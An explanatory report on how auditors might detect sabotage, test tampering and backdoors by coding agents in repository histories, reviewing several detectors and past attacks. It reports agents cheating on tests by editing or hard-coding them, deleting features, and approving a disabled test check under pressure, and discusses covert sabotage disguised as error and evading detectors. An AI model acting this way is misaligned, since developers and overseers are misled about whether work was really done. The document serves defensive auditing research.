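# Auditing coding agents' repository histories for sabotage and test tampering

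## What a repository history records and what an auditor looks for

Most software projects keep a repository history, an ordered record of every change to their files. Programmers use it to find the change that introduced a fault and undo it. Security researchers have also built tools that search it for malicious changes, usually made by a hostile contributor or someone who has taken over a trusted account. Many changes now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit code with little step-by-step direction. An auditor reads the history afterwards for signs that an agent cheated on its tests, loosened a security check or introduced a flaw. It is far from clear that tools designed to catch human attackers can do this.

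Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax on some orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent reports success and all the tests pass. (A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected value.) The history shows one new change, which alters four lines in the file that calculates the tax and one line in the test file. A test that used to expect a tax of 8.25 on a certain order now expects 8.24. The old figure may have been wrong because the tax rules require rounding down, or the agent may have failed to get the code to produce 8.25 and changed the test instead. The history would show the same five changed lines in either case.

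### What each step leaves behind

A commit is one recorded change in a repository's history. According to the documentation of Git, the program most projects use to keep that history, a commit contains the full contents of every file at that moment, a pointer to the previous commit, a message, and an author and a committer, each with a time. The author wrote the change and the committer entered it in the record; they are often the same person. Git works out the list of changed lines (the "diff") on request by comparing the commit with the previous one, rather than storing it.

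So the shop's old test still exists in full, and anyone with a copy of the repository can run it against the new code. The test will fail, but that only shows that the new code's result differs by a cent from the amount in the old test, which the auditor already knew.

On hosting sites such as GitHub, a change often reaches the main version of a project through a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits, which has a title and a written description. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) counted the commits, files touched and lines added and deleted in pull requests, and measured how closely each description matched its code. Agents' descriptions matched slightly better than people's. This is at best mildly reassuring about agents' honesty, since "corrects tax rounding and updates the test" would accurately describe the shop's commit under either story.

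Code review adds a reviewer's judgment to the history. As GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and can attach remarks to single lines. The conversation stays in the pull request's timeline. If a reviewer of the tax fix had asked "why 8.24?", the reply might be the most useful thing in the record. An approval without comments is weak evidence that anyone looked at the line.

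Many projects also run their tests automatically on each proposed change. The result appears beside the commit as a status check, such as success, failure, skipped or timed out, sometimes with a detailed log. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success", so a green mark can mean that the tests passed or that they never ran. From 1 October 2026, GitHub deletes these results after 90 days by default, according to its *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026). That is also the maximum for public repositories, where GitHub used to keep them for more than 400 days. An auditor who gets to the tax fix half a year later will still find the commit, but not the record of its test run.

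Auditors can derive further facts from these records. Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Anomalicious*, built a tool that checks whether a commit is unusually large for the project or its author, whether it touches sensitive files such as build settings, whether the author has worked on those files before, and whether the project rejected a related pull request. It also assesses how much to trust the author, based on their past record. They caution that unusual behaviour is not always malicious. Malicious behaviour can also look normal, as in the tax fix, which is a small edit to two ordinary files. If the agent has worked there for months, none of these checks would flag it.

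### Three kinds of harmful change

Test tampering means making tests pass by changing, skipping or special-casing them instead of doing the task. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which it was easy to cheat, for example by editing the test files or hard-coding the test cases. A hard-coded program returns the right answers for the tested inputs without solving the problem. They caught both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheating outright. Editing leaves a mark in a test file, such as a new expected value, a missing comparison or an instruction to skip. Hard-coding can leave the test files untouched, so the auditor has to notice something odd in the program itself, such as a condition that applies only to the input used in the test.

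A changed test is poor evidence of tampering on its own, because honest programmers often change tests. Software engineers call changing a program and its tests together "test-production co-evolution", and Milanese et al. (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, describe it as one of the normal forms of a pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes in which agents tried to make software faster, and 37% of them touched a test file. Nearly all of those added or modified tests, and three removed some. Google has an agent that proposes repairs for its programmers' failing tests, and the agent's instructions, printed in *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), allow it to update a test's expected values, which is what happened to the shop's 8.25.

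A new test file does not guarantee a new check. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, points out that a test without an explicit comparison runs the code but verifies nothing about its behaviour. An auditor who only counts test files will overestimate how much was checked.

An agent weakens a security check when it removes or loosens code meant to refuse something, such as a login without a password, a request from the wrong user or an expired certificate. The change typically appears as a short deletion or an altered setting, and its location can help an auditor find it. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count a pull request as security-related if its stated purpose or its code concerns matters such as logins and permissions, cryptography or secure configuration, and an auditor can search for changes in those areas. Test results are less helpful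 because, as Siddiq and colleagues warn, errors in such code may get past both the tests and static analysis (programs that look for faults in code without running it). For example, a test that checks only whether legitimate users can log in will still pass if a change lets everyone log in.

A subtle flaw leaves the least evidence in the history. The code looks like a competent attempt at the task and goes wrong only in rare conditions, such as when an input is longer than expected. The tests are unchanged, and the commit message is accurate but incomplete. The most serious version is a backdoor, hidden code that gives access or privileges to someone who knows how to trigger it. Names, dates and line counts are almost useless for finding these flaws, so a person or program has to understand what the code does.

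### Sabotage, gaming and error

Any of these changes, including the shop's 8.24, can come from an agent that intends harm, one that is only trying to get a passing grade, or one that made a mistake. Covert sabotage is a deliberate harmful change presented as ordinary work. In gaming, the agent pursues whatever counts as success, usually passing tests, regardless of whether the software works. An honest error can result from simply misreading a rule.

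An agent's mistakes can do damage that looks like sabotage. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents were told to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working without outside feedback, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 made needless edits in all 25 of its runs. Fable 5.1, a stronger model from the same company, made needless edits in 20 runs and in the other five deleted the feature that the pull request was meant to add. An auditor who found one of those deletions in a repository's history, without knowing about the experiment, could reasonably suspect sabotage. The more likely explanation is that an agent told to fix something will make changes even when none are needed.

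People can also talk an agent into weakening a test. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 in a simulated team, with instructions that forbade changes to the tests. A colleague in a hurry to release asked it to approve disabling a failing test, and it refused. The colleague then submitted a pull request that disabled only the one failing check inside the test, and the model approved it as a much narrower change. In a real repository, the history would show a disabled check, a note promising to restore it later, and an approval. An auditor couldn't tell from those records whether the agent gave way to a colleague or wanted the check gone.

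A saboteur, unlike an agent that makes a mistake, has a reason to make its change look innocent, and the best disguise for a deliberate flaw is an ordinary mistake. A single commit will therefore rarely show whether a flaw was deliberate. Most detectors that work on histories only flag changes and leave the motive to whoever investigates.

### How agents' commits are recognised

An auditor must first identify which work in the repository came from agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that agents leave. Some agents have their own account on the hosting site and appear there as the author. Others commit under the developer's name and add a line to the commit message that lists the agent as co-author. An agent's name may also appear in a label on the pull request or in the name of the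 branch that the pull request proposes to merge. An agent's configuration files show that somebody set it up in the project, but not which commits it wrote.

GitHub's agent, Copilot, leaves an unusually full record. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes commits that name Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author, and that link to the session log. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the cloud version has also signed each commit cryptographically since April 2026, which lets a reader confirm that the commit came from the agent. Ordinary commit metadata can't confirm this because, as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes, anyone can write any co-author line, and genuine ones can disappear when a project squashes several commits into one at merging.

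Most labels are also optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, report that users of Claude Code can replace its attribution with any text and that users of Cursor, another popular agent, can turn its attribution off. According to a reply on Cursor's forum, under the heading *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, this setting applies only to agents on the user's own machine, and Cursor's cloud agents always commit under their own identity. Robbes and colleagues also found projects with instructions that forbid the agent to sign its commits.

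The share of agent commits an auditor finds depends on which traces the auditor searches for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a public archive. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Even the combined figure is a minimum, since some agents leave no trace in the commits. The true number is known for one project, a computer-checkable mathematical proof described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026). Language models produced all 2,778 of its commits, but only 788 (28.4%) carry any sign of an agent. This was not deliberate concealment, because in the early months the agents ran on the researchers' machines and committed under the researchers' names by default.

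Labels can also credit an AI with work it didn't do. In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding Copilot as co-author to commits that people had written without it, in some cases with the AI features switched off. Microsoft reversed the change after complaints, as It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author* recounts.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether agents can be recognised by style, without labels, on 7.8 million commits with the signatures removed. Agents were recognisable mostly by the length of their commit messages (typically 73 words for Claude Code, against 10 for people) and the size of their changes, and much less by the code itself. When the best detector marked a commit as an agent's, it was right about one time in three. The researchers conclude that such scores can help decide what to review first but cannot replace a label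 made at the time of the commit. For now, undisclosed agent work is mostly mixed in with human commits, so an audit that selects commits by label misses it.

### How to score a detector

"Right one time in three" is one of several easily confused ways to score a detector. In an invented example, a project has 1,000 commits, 20 of them bad, and a detector flags 65 commits.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
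|---|---|---|---|
| Bad commits | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless commits | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad commits that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless commits that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged commits that are bad, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The base rate is the share of all commits that are bad, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

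A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate sounds good, and yet three of every four alarms in the table are false. The cause is the base rate. Harmless commits outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. Writing d for the detection rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate,

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

When only 2 in 1,000 commits are bad, the same detector's precision drops to about 3%, or about thirty false alarms for each real find. On a test set where half the commits are bad, its precision rises to 94%. Researchers often build test sets this way because bad examples are scarce and equal numbers are convenient, but the resulting precision figures don't apply to a working repository.

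## Detectors of suspicious contributors, tested on past attacks

Some detectors judge a commit mainly by who made it, when, how large it was and which files it touched, comparing these with what is usual for the project or the person. They barely look at the code, so they work in any programming language and might catch a backdoor that no code scanner would recognise. The approach is hard to test because, as Gonzalez and colleagues point out, projects often delete malicious commits from their histories after finding them. Researchers therefore have few real attacks to work with, and papers keep reusing the same handful.

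### How Anomalicious decides

Gonzalez and colleagues' tool, Anomalicious, runs five checks on each commit. To check size, it uses seven counts: lines added and removed, files added, removed, modified and renamed, and different file types. A count is an outlier if it lies more than two standard deviations from the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely values usually spread). The mean can be the project's or the commit author's own, and the choice can change which commits are outliers. In *Can You Trust the Commit?*, Shree imagines a 2,000-line commit that is an outlier for the project, where 20 lines is typical, but not for the contributor, who typically writes 1,500.

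The tool identifies sensitive files by their extensions, such as .json, .xml, .yml or .jar. Most of these files configure, build or package the software, and an attacker can alter them to bring in outside code without changing the program's own source. File history covers whether the author has changed a file before and what share of its past commits the author made. The person with the largest share is the file's owner, and others with a substantial share count as major contributors.

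To decide whether to trust an author, the tool checks whether it can identify the author's username, whether the account is new, whether the author has made few commits, whether this commit is the author's first, whether at least half of the author's commits fell on one day, whether the author joined only recently, and whether the project rejected at least half of the author's pull requests. It labels an author who fails half of these checks "untrusted". It also notes whether the commit belongs to a pull request that the project closed without merging.

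Seven rules turn this evidence into a decision about each commit.

| Evidence | A commit breaks the rule if |
|---|---|
| Sensitive files | it touches at least one |
| File history | the author is not new, but has never changed a set share of these files |
| File history | the author is not new, but is neither owner nor major contributor for at least 75% of these files |
| Size and file history | it adds an unusual number of files and touches none where the author is owner or major contributor |
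| Size | a set share of its size counts are outliers |
| Trust | the author is untrusted |
| Pull requests | it belongs to a rejected pull request |

The tool then calculates the share of applicable rules that the commit broke, counting each rule equally, and flags the commit if that share reaches a threshold. One broken rule is normally not enough to flag a commit, which protects newcomers and people who edit a build file for good reasons. The tool also prints which rules a flagged commit broke and by how much, so a maintainer can see why it was flagged.

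### Two experiments with different settings

Gonzalez and colleagues first ran the tool on 100 projects from npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. Each project had at least 100 commits and none had a known malicious one, so the experiment measured only how often the tool raises an alarm. It flagged under 1% of commits in 56 of the projects, under 2% in 86 and under 5% in 99. The researchers had tried eight combinations of settings on these same projects and kept the one that flagged least, a lenient criterion because settings that never flagged anything would have met it best.

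The researchers looked more closely at the web framework Angular.js, where the tool flagged 34 of 8,978 commits. Only five of those changed the framework's own source code. Most of the others updated dependencies (outside packages that a project relies on), switched build tools or did similar housekeeping, often in files that the author had never touched before. Half of them referred to an issue or a merged pull request, which helped the researchers understand what each commit was for. Anomalicious did not take this reassuring evidence into account, because its rules only count against a commit.

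The second experiment used 15 projects, each with a known malicious commit, and the tool found that commit in eight (53%). For this test the researchers lowered the voting threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 and the share of size counts that must be outliers from 50% to 40%. They also changed one ownership setting. Again they chose the values by trying several on the test projects.

No single configuration of the tool both found 53.33% of malicious commits and flagged under 1% of commits in most projects, although the paper's abstract makes it seem that one did by reporting the two results in the same sentence. In the eight projects where the tool found the malicious commit, it flagged between 3% and 57% of all commits. The highest percentages exaggerate the review burden because they come from tiny projects, such as one where the tool flagged four of seven commits. Even so, across all 15 projects,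 the tool raised 114 flags to find eight malicious commits.

The 15 cases are also not very varied, since 13 are infections by the same worm, Octopus Scanner, which spreads through projects written in the NetBeans programming environment. The worm copies itself into the projects on an infected computer and alters their build files so that it runs whenever someone builds the software. The programmer then unknowingly commits the infected files. The tool found seven of these 13 infections. It also found the case in event-stream but missed the one in minimap, a text editor add-on into which somebody had inserted advertising.

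Octopus Scanner also first prompted the researchers to include sensitive files, and the worm's files have extensions on their list. All eight commits that the tool found broke that rule, but so did six of the seven that it missed. The tool missed the seven because too little else about them was unusual, and it rated the author as trusted in every one. That rating is expected for a worm, because its commits carry the name of the project's regular programmer, who did nothing out of character. In seven of the 15 projects, the malicious commit was also the first one, so there was no earlier behaviour to compare it with.

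### What the tool saw in event-stream

On 9 September 2018, a contributor to event-stream, a JavaScript package with about 1.9 million downloads a week, made a commit with the message "add flat map". It changed four files and added a dependency on another package, which contained code for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets. The owner had earlier given this contributor extra rights over the project. Nothing in the commit looked harmful, and a reviewer would have seen a new dependency with a plausible name.

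Anomalicious flagged the commit because it touched two sensitive files, package.json, which lists the dependencies, and package-lock.json, which fixes their versions. The commit was also large for this author, with three files modified against an average of 1.31 and three file types against an average of 1.19. Anomalicious reported two of six rules broken (33.33%) and rated the author as trusted.

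That share just meets the second experiment's threshold of 0.33 but is well short of the 0.5 used in the first. The tool would therefore have missed the attack with the first experiment's settings, although event-stream is an npm package like the 100 projects tested there. With those settings, the commit might also have broken only one rule, because three outliers among seven counts make 43%, which is above the second experiment's 40% requirement but below the first's 50%.

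The "trusted" rating is also somewhat doubtful. Two of the trust checks concern how new the account is and how recently the person joined, and the tool measures both from the day of the analysis rather than the day of the commit. These checks can therefore hardly ever flag anyone in a test on attacks that are months or years old. The event-stream attacker might have failed them in 2018. A version that used the commit date could do better on old histories, but nobody has reported testing one.

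The tool flagged 11 of event-stream's 291 commits in all. The other ten reorganised code or added dependencies, and the researchers saw nothing suspicious in them. Cutting 291 commits to 11 would save an auditor a lot of reading, but the auditor would still have to work out which new dependency was the bad one, and the metadata doesn't help with that.

### Learning normal collaboration instead of writing rules

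Handwritten rules can miss attacks that their writers didn't anticipate. *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories* (Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a neural network to recognize normal work in a repository.

They start with an attack on PHP, the programming language behind many websites. In March 2021 somebody impersonating a maintainer pushed a backdoor to its repository with a message that described it as a typo fix. The commit came at about six in the morning, while the maintainer's previous 20 had all come after six in the evening. A second malicious commit followed. A rule that checks commits one at a time would not connect the two, so the researchers represent the whole history as a graph, with points (nodes) joined by arrows.

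The graph has nodes for branches, developers, commits, files and methods (named pieces of code within a file). Arrows run from each developer to their commits, from each commit to the next one and to the files and methods it changed, from each file to its methods, and from each branch to its commits. Every node also holds data. A developer's node has the account's age, the number of past commits and, where known, a location, and a commit's node has its message, its time and whether somebody signed it off. The graph also includes some measures of the code, such as how complex a method is, so this detector does not rely purely on metadata.

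The network turns all this into numbers and repeatedly mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. A commit's final description thus reflects its author, its files and the commits around it. In a first round of training, the network learns to compress the graph and rebuild it. In a second, it learns to place ordinary nodes close together around a centre c. If φ(x) is the position that the network gives to node x, the training penalty is roughly

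‖φ(x) − c‖ for an ordinary node, and 1 / ‖φ(x) − c‖ for an anomalous one.

The penalty stays low only if the network moves ordinary nodes towards the centre and anomalous ones away from it. After training, a node's distance from the centre is its anomaly score, and the detector flags commits beyond one standard deviation.

Real attacks were too scarce to supply the anomalous examples, so the researchers made their own. They took 90 ordinary projects and added altered copies of commits, for example with a random author or with the time or message of another commit. The detector found 88% of these artificial anomalies at a false alarm rate of 22%. It did worst on mismatched messages, with 65% accuracy. This weakness matters because a commit that adds a backdoor but is described as a "typo fix" has this kind of mismatch.

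The clue about working hours may not survive the conversion into numbers either. The paper encodes the hour h as

time = ½ (1 − cos(2πh / 24)),

which rises from 0 at midnight to 1 at noon and falls back again. Six in the morning and six in the evening both come out as 0.5. The detector did find the PHP attack, but the paper's explanation mentions that the second commit was unsigned, not that it came at an odd hour.

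### What the 19 cases show

Ganz and colleagues tested the detector on 19 infected repositories with a total of 6,656 commits. It found the malicious commit in 15 of the repositories (78.9%). They report two false alarm rates, 10.75% and 0.70%, which are easy to confuse.

The 10.75% is the unweighted average of the projects' separate rates. Three tiny projects, of 35, 15 and 7 commits, account for almost nine-tenths of it, because the detector flagged at least half of their harmless commits. The 0.70% is supposed to be the rate over all commits together, which corresponds to 47 false alarms, but it does not match the paper's own results for individual projects. The rates for PHP and Gentoo alone imply more than 70 false alarms, and the rates for all 19 projects imply about 154, or 2.3%. The paper's precision of 24% (15 real finds among 62 flags) uses the lower count. With the higher count,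 it would be about 9%.

The researchers also ran three other detectors on the same cases. The first was their reimplementation of Anomalicious, whose code was not public. The second was an older statistical detector that looks for commits unlike earlier ones. The third was a one-class support vector machine, a simpler learning method that used the same data as their network but without the graph. Eleven of the 19 cases are again from Octopus Scanner, so it makes sense to separate them from the rest.

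| Detector | Worm cases found (of 11) | Other cases found (of 8) | False alarm rate, average over projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration graph | 11 | 4 | 10.75% |
| Anomalicious, rewritten | 3 | 2 | 9.77% |
| Older statistical detector | 2 | 1 | 6.68% |
| Same data, no graph | 11 | 2 | 37.95% |

The perfect score on the worm is weak evidence that the detector works, because a rule that flagged every commit would also have found all eleven cases. Six of the eleven repositories contain a single commit, so they had no collaboration to learn from and no harmless commits to flag by mistake. According to the paper, the detector recognised the worm by its file, cache.dat. The method without the graph also found all eleven, and in five of the repositories it did so by flagging every commit.

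Excluding the worm, the graph detector found four of eight cases, well below 78.9%, and two of those four belong to the same 2018 break-in at Gentoo. This is still the best result in the table, with few false alarms in some larger projects, such as about three in event-stream. In two of the four cases it missed, minimap and a browser extension called The Great Suspender, the maintainers planted the backdoor themselves. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the detector therefore had little basis for marking the author as unusual.

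Anomalicious did much worse here than in its own paper, and the rewritten version missed event-stream. A likely reason is that Ganz and colleagues set the thresholds to flag as few commits as possible, much as in the first experiment of the original paper. At a threshold of 0.5, the event-stream commit is not flagged. Shree warns against comparing the two papers' headline rates of 53.33% and 78.9%, because they come from different sets of attacks. Only the comparison on the same 19 cases is fair, and even that relies on the rewritten version of Anomalicious.

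To simulate an attacker who tries to make a commit blend in, the researchers randomly deleted nodes from the graphs and measured how well the detector still separated normal from anomalous nodes. In the larger projects, its performance declined as they deleted more nodes. Random deletion is a weak substitute for deliberate evasion, so the test provides little evidence about a determined attacker who knows how the detector works and plans around it.

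Other researchers are not convinced that such tools are ready for daily use. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) call a machine-learning detector of this type a partial solution that still yields many false alarms.

### Searches built around one attacker

Neither test set includes the best-known attack of recent years, the backdoor that a contributor called Jia Tan (username JiaT75) put into the compression library XZ Utils in 2024 after two years of useful work. Nealon (2025) asked in *Beneath the Mask* whether simple searches of public contribution data could have picked out Jia Tan. Nealon collected the histories of XZ Utils and 19 similar projects, all components used by systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux systems.

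The first search was for people who, soon after joining a project, had merged their own pull requests without anyone else reviewing them. Nealon narrowed the list in steps.

| Condition | People left |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least one pull request | 1,996 |
| Merged their own without anyone else's review | 40 |
| First did so within 24 months of their first commit | 19 |
| Made their first commit within the last four years | 7 |
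| Made their first commit before that first merge | 4 |

One of the four was JiaT75, who had reached this point after 10 months. The other three were innocent. One had met the previous principal maintainer in person before taking over the role, another was a veteran who had used a different email address for early work, and the third shared a company email domain with the project's maintainer.

Nealon next searched for people who had made a large share of commits in a short time. JiaT75 wrote 17.4% of all commits to XZ Utils while being present for 12.5% of its history. Nealon set looser limits, more than 5% of commits and less than 20% of the history, and again excluded anyone who had started over four years earlier. That left JiaT75 and three legitimate maintainers, one of whom had also appeared in the first search.

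The search narrowed 1,996 names to four, which a person could check in an afternoon. It also covers behaviour that began early. JiaT75 first merged an unreviewed pull request in December 2022, more than a year before the backdoor, so an alert then could have been useful.

However, the search was tested on only one attacker, JiaT75, and Nealon took the criteria from published accounts of what that attacker had done, so it is unsurprising that the search found JiaT75. The filters fit this case so closely that the same search run after January 2026 would miss the attacker, because JiaT75's first commit dates from late January 2022 and the search has a four-year limit. Nobody knows how many other infiltrators these criteria would catch.

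The attacker also did not stand out from the innocent people on the list. The new principal maintainer had merged 43 unreviewed pull requests, compared with JiaT75's 24, and had started doing so after two months instead of ten. The meeting with the previous maintainer and a confirmed job at a large technology company cleared this person. Nealon advises anyone who follows up such alerts not to presume bad intent.

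*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) examines the same case with a wider range of signals, combining the commits with discussions on GitHub and the project's mailing list. It compares Jia Tan with the longtime maintainer. Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with the maintainer's 47. Jia Tan's influence on the project, measured by links between authors and files, peaked around the time of the malicious commits. Some of those commits were also made at unusual hours.

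They also measured the tone of Jia Tan's messages and stylistic features such as sentence length and punctuation. A program that sorts texts into groups separated the messages best when it made two groups, and the researchers suggest that two people may have shared the account. The evidence for this is thin, because such a program will divide any collection of messages into two groups if set to do so, and one person may well write differently when announcing a release than when arguing about a bug.

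The other signals also have innocent explanations. Welsh and colleagues note that Jia Tan sometimes made harmless commits at odd hours. The large changes may partly reflect the kind of work involved. Przymus and Durieux (2025) found in *Wolves in the Repository* that most of the attacker's contribution was documentation and translation, where one commit can replace a whole file of text. Welsh and colleagues present their analysis as motivation for a future system, not as a tested detector. They suggest using several signals that change together to choose which code to examine closely, rather than to identify an attacker. They did not check how often the same signals change together for ordinary volunteers who become maintainers.

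### A contributor with a past

*Unsupervised Detection of Anomalous Commits in Software Repositories* (Soveizi, Candeias and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer detector that does not consider who wrote a commit. It describes each commit by 17 features, such as the number of lines changed, the readability of the message and how deep in the folders the changed files lie, then uses standard statistical methods to pick out commits that are unusual for the project. The researchers ran it on five large projects and surveyed experts to check whether the results mattered in practice. The test included no known attacks, so it does not show whether the method can find one.

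The features that these studies use overlap a good deal.

| What the detector measures | Examples | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | lines added and removed, files added or renamed | Gonzalez and colleagues, Welsh and colleagues, Soveizi and colleagues |
| Files involved | sensitive types, place in the folders | Gonzalez and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues, Soveizi and colleagues |
| Author's past with those files | first change, share of earlier commits | Gonzalez and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues |
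| Author's standing | account age, number or share of commits, influence | Gonzalez and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues, Nealon, Welsh and colleagues |
| Working times | hour, weekday, many commits on one day | Gonzalez and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues, Welsh and colleagues |
| Review | rejected pull requests, merging without review | Gonzalez and colleagues, Nealon |
| Language | words, length or readability of commit messages, tone of discussions | Ganz and colleagues, Welsh and colleagues, Soveizi and colleagues |

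All the detectors except the one that uses no author data rely on the assumption that a contributor is one person with a history, and that an attack will differ from that history or from how people normally earn their place in a project. That is sometimes true, as in the Gentoo break-in, where someone who had never committed to the repository changed a rarely touched script to delete the home folder of whoever ran it. Both the graph detector and the rewritten Anomalicious caught this attack.

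The assumption fails when the harmful commit comes from one of the project's own developers, as it did with the maintainers who planted backdoors and the programmers who unknowingly committed a worm. A patient attacker can also build a normal history first. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits by Jia Tan, and consider the rest very hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer's work. If most of a person's history is cover, comparing new commits with it tests only whether they are consistent with that cover.

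In *ARMS*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025) propose giving every contributor a security reputation based on past work across many projects. They argue that Jia Tan would have scored low on joining XZ Utils in October 2021, because the account was less than a year old and had little public work. By 2024, however, the account had more than two years of accepted contributions. Kalu and colleagues concede that no reputation system works against insiders who deliberately build trust, though they add that doing so takes a lot of effort. They exclude stolen accounts, because the reputation then belongs to someone other than the attacker.

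Their proposal also covers coding agents. They argue that a reputation score for an agent means nothing until a project can tell which agent, version and operator produced a commit, because one person may run several agents, and an agent may keep its name while the model behind it changes.

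## Detectors that examine the changed code, tested on planted backdoors

Some detectors ignore who made a change and examine the changed code, either by running the program before and after the change or by having a language model read the change. In principle, they could therefore catch a backdoor committed by a trusted maintainer or by an agent that has worked on a project for months.

Because real attacks are scarce, researchers mostly test these detectors on planted backdoors. They write a backdoor into a real project and see whether the detector finds it. They know where each backdoor is, and they can run the detector on the same code without the backdoor to count false alarms. But people or language models invented these backdoors, and a real saboteur may do something else.

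### How Lily decides

Kokkonis and colleagues built a detector called Lily on top of fuzzing, a common way to look for crashes. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, mostly random alterations of earlier ones, and keeps each input that reaches code no earlier input had reached. A backdoor normally doesn't crash anything, so Lily instead records which types of system call the program makes on each input. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Lily then checks a change in four steps.

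1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions and records every combination of call types that occurs. These combinations are its picture of normal behaviour.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces a combination that is already in the picture, Lily treats the input as safe.
3. If the combination is not in the picture, Lily runs the old version on the same input. It raises an alarm only if the old version behaves differently.
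4. After an alarm, it lists the changed lines that the input executed and that led to the unusual calls.

Lily therefore raises an alarm only for behaviour that is both unusual for the new version and absent from the old one. Basing normal behaviour on the new version, even though it is the one under suspicion, prevents many false alarms. For example, if a harmless commit makes a server log every request, the old version never did so, but the new version does it for all the saved inputs too, so Lily classifies the logging as normal.

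The paper illustrates this with vsFTPd, a file transfer server. In 2011 attackers replaced its official download with a version in which a username containing ":)" opened a remote command line with full control of the machine. When Lily compares this version with the previous release, the fuzzer eventually generates such a username. The server responds with a combination of calls that no saved input produces and that the previous release does not produce either. The two releases differ by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily's report narrows these to seven lines in one file. Those seven lines open a network connection and attach a command line to it, so a reviewer can recognise the backdoor without reading the other changes.

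### Detection and false alarms

The test used 13 programs from a collection of backdoors that the same researchers had published earlier. They planted one backdoor in a commit to each program. For harmless changes, they sampled 36 commits from each of 12 programs, 432 in all, leaving out vsFTPd because it has no public history. They also compared 50 pairs of releases that the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu had shipped, with and without a backdoor in the newer release. Fuzzing is partly random, so they repeated every ten-minute run 20 times.

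| | Runs on backdoored changes that raised an alarm | Runs on harmless changes that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 233 of 260 (90%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Releases | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Lily found each backdoor in at least one of 20 runs, but a project would normally run it only once per commit, so the 90% average is more useful. The lowest rate was 13 of 20 runs, for a commit to the audio library libsndfile.

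A few commits and releases caused most of the false alarms. Four PHP commits, each merging a large and scattered set of changes, caused 12 of the 17 false alarms on commits. Two releases of libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 on releases, because every run flagged them. Most projects would thus get no false alarms for long periods, while an unlucky one might get the same false alarm on every run. Even so, the 0.2% false alarm rate is far below the rates of detectors that look at contributors. If 2 in 1,000 commits were bad, about half of Lily's alarms would be real, compared with about 3% for the hypothetical detector with a 5% false alarm rate. Kokkonis and colleagues could not get the collaboration-graph detector of Ganz and colleagues to run, so nobody has compared it directly with Lily.

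To find out whether Lily needs both of its conditions, the researchers removed one at a time.

| Condition for an alarm | False alarms, commits | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour only | 14% | 20% |
| New behaviour only | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Used alone, the two conditions raise false alarms on different programs. In 720 runs on harmless commits to ProFTPD, another file transfer server, unusual behaviour alone raised 393 false alarms and new behaviour alone raised only 19. On one part of PHP, unusual behaviour alone raised none and new behaviour alone raised 502. New behaviour alone raises especially many false alarms on releases, which collect months or years of legitimate changes. The researchers did not report how many backdoors each condition would catch by itself, so it is unknown how many are missed by requiring both. The number can't be large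 for commits, where the full tool still caught 90% of backdoors.

Kokkonis and colleagues also tested Lily against an attacker who tries to interfere with it. Under one adversarial condition, detection fell from 90% to 54% on commits and from 83% to 46% on releases. A hardened mode restored the original detection rates, but false alarms rose to about 3% on harmless commits and to 18% on harmless releases. They suggest using this mode periodically, on a random sample of changes.

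Lily can only check code that the fuzzer runs. The fuzzer feeds generated inputs to a program through a harness, a small piece of code that developers write, and many older harnesses exercise only part of the program. Across 337 commits that changed code, fuzzing covered about 32% of the lines on average. But the fuzzer could reach all the planted backdoors, since Lily found each of them at least once. Lily's detection rate for harmful changes in arbitrary places would therefore probably be lower than 90%, though the researchers note that coverage is nearly complete with modern harnesses.

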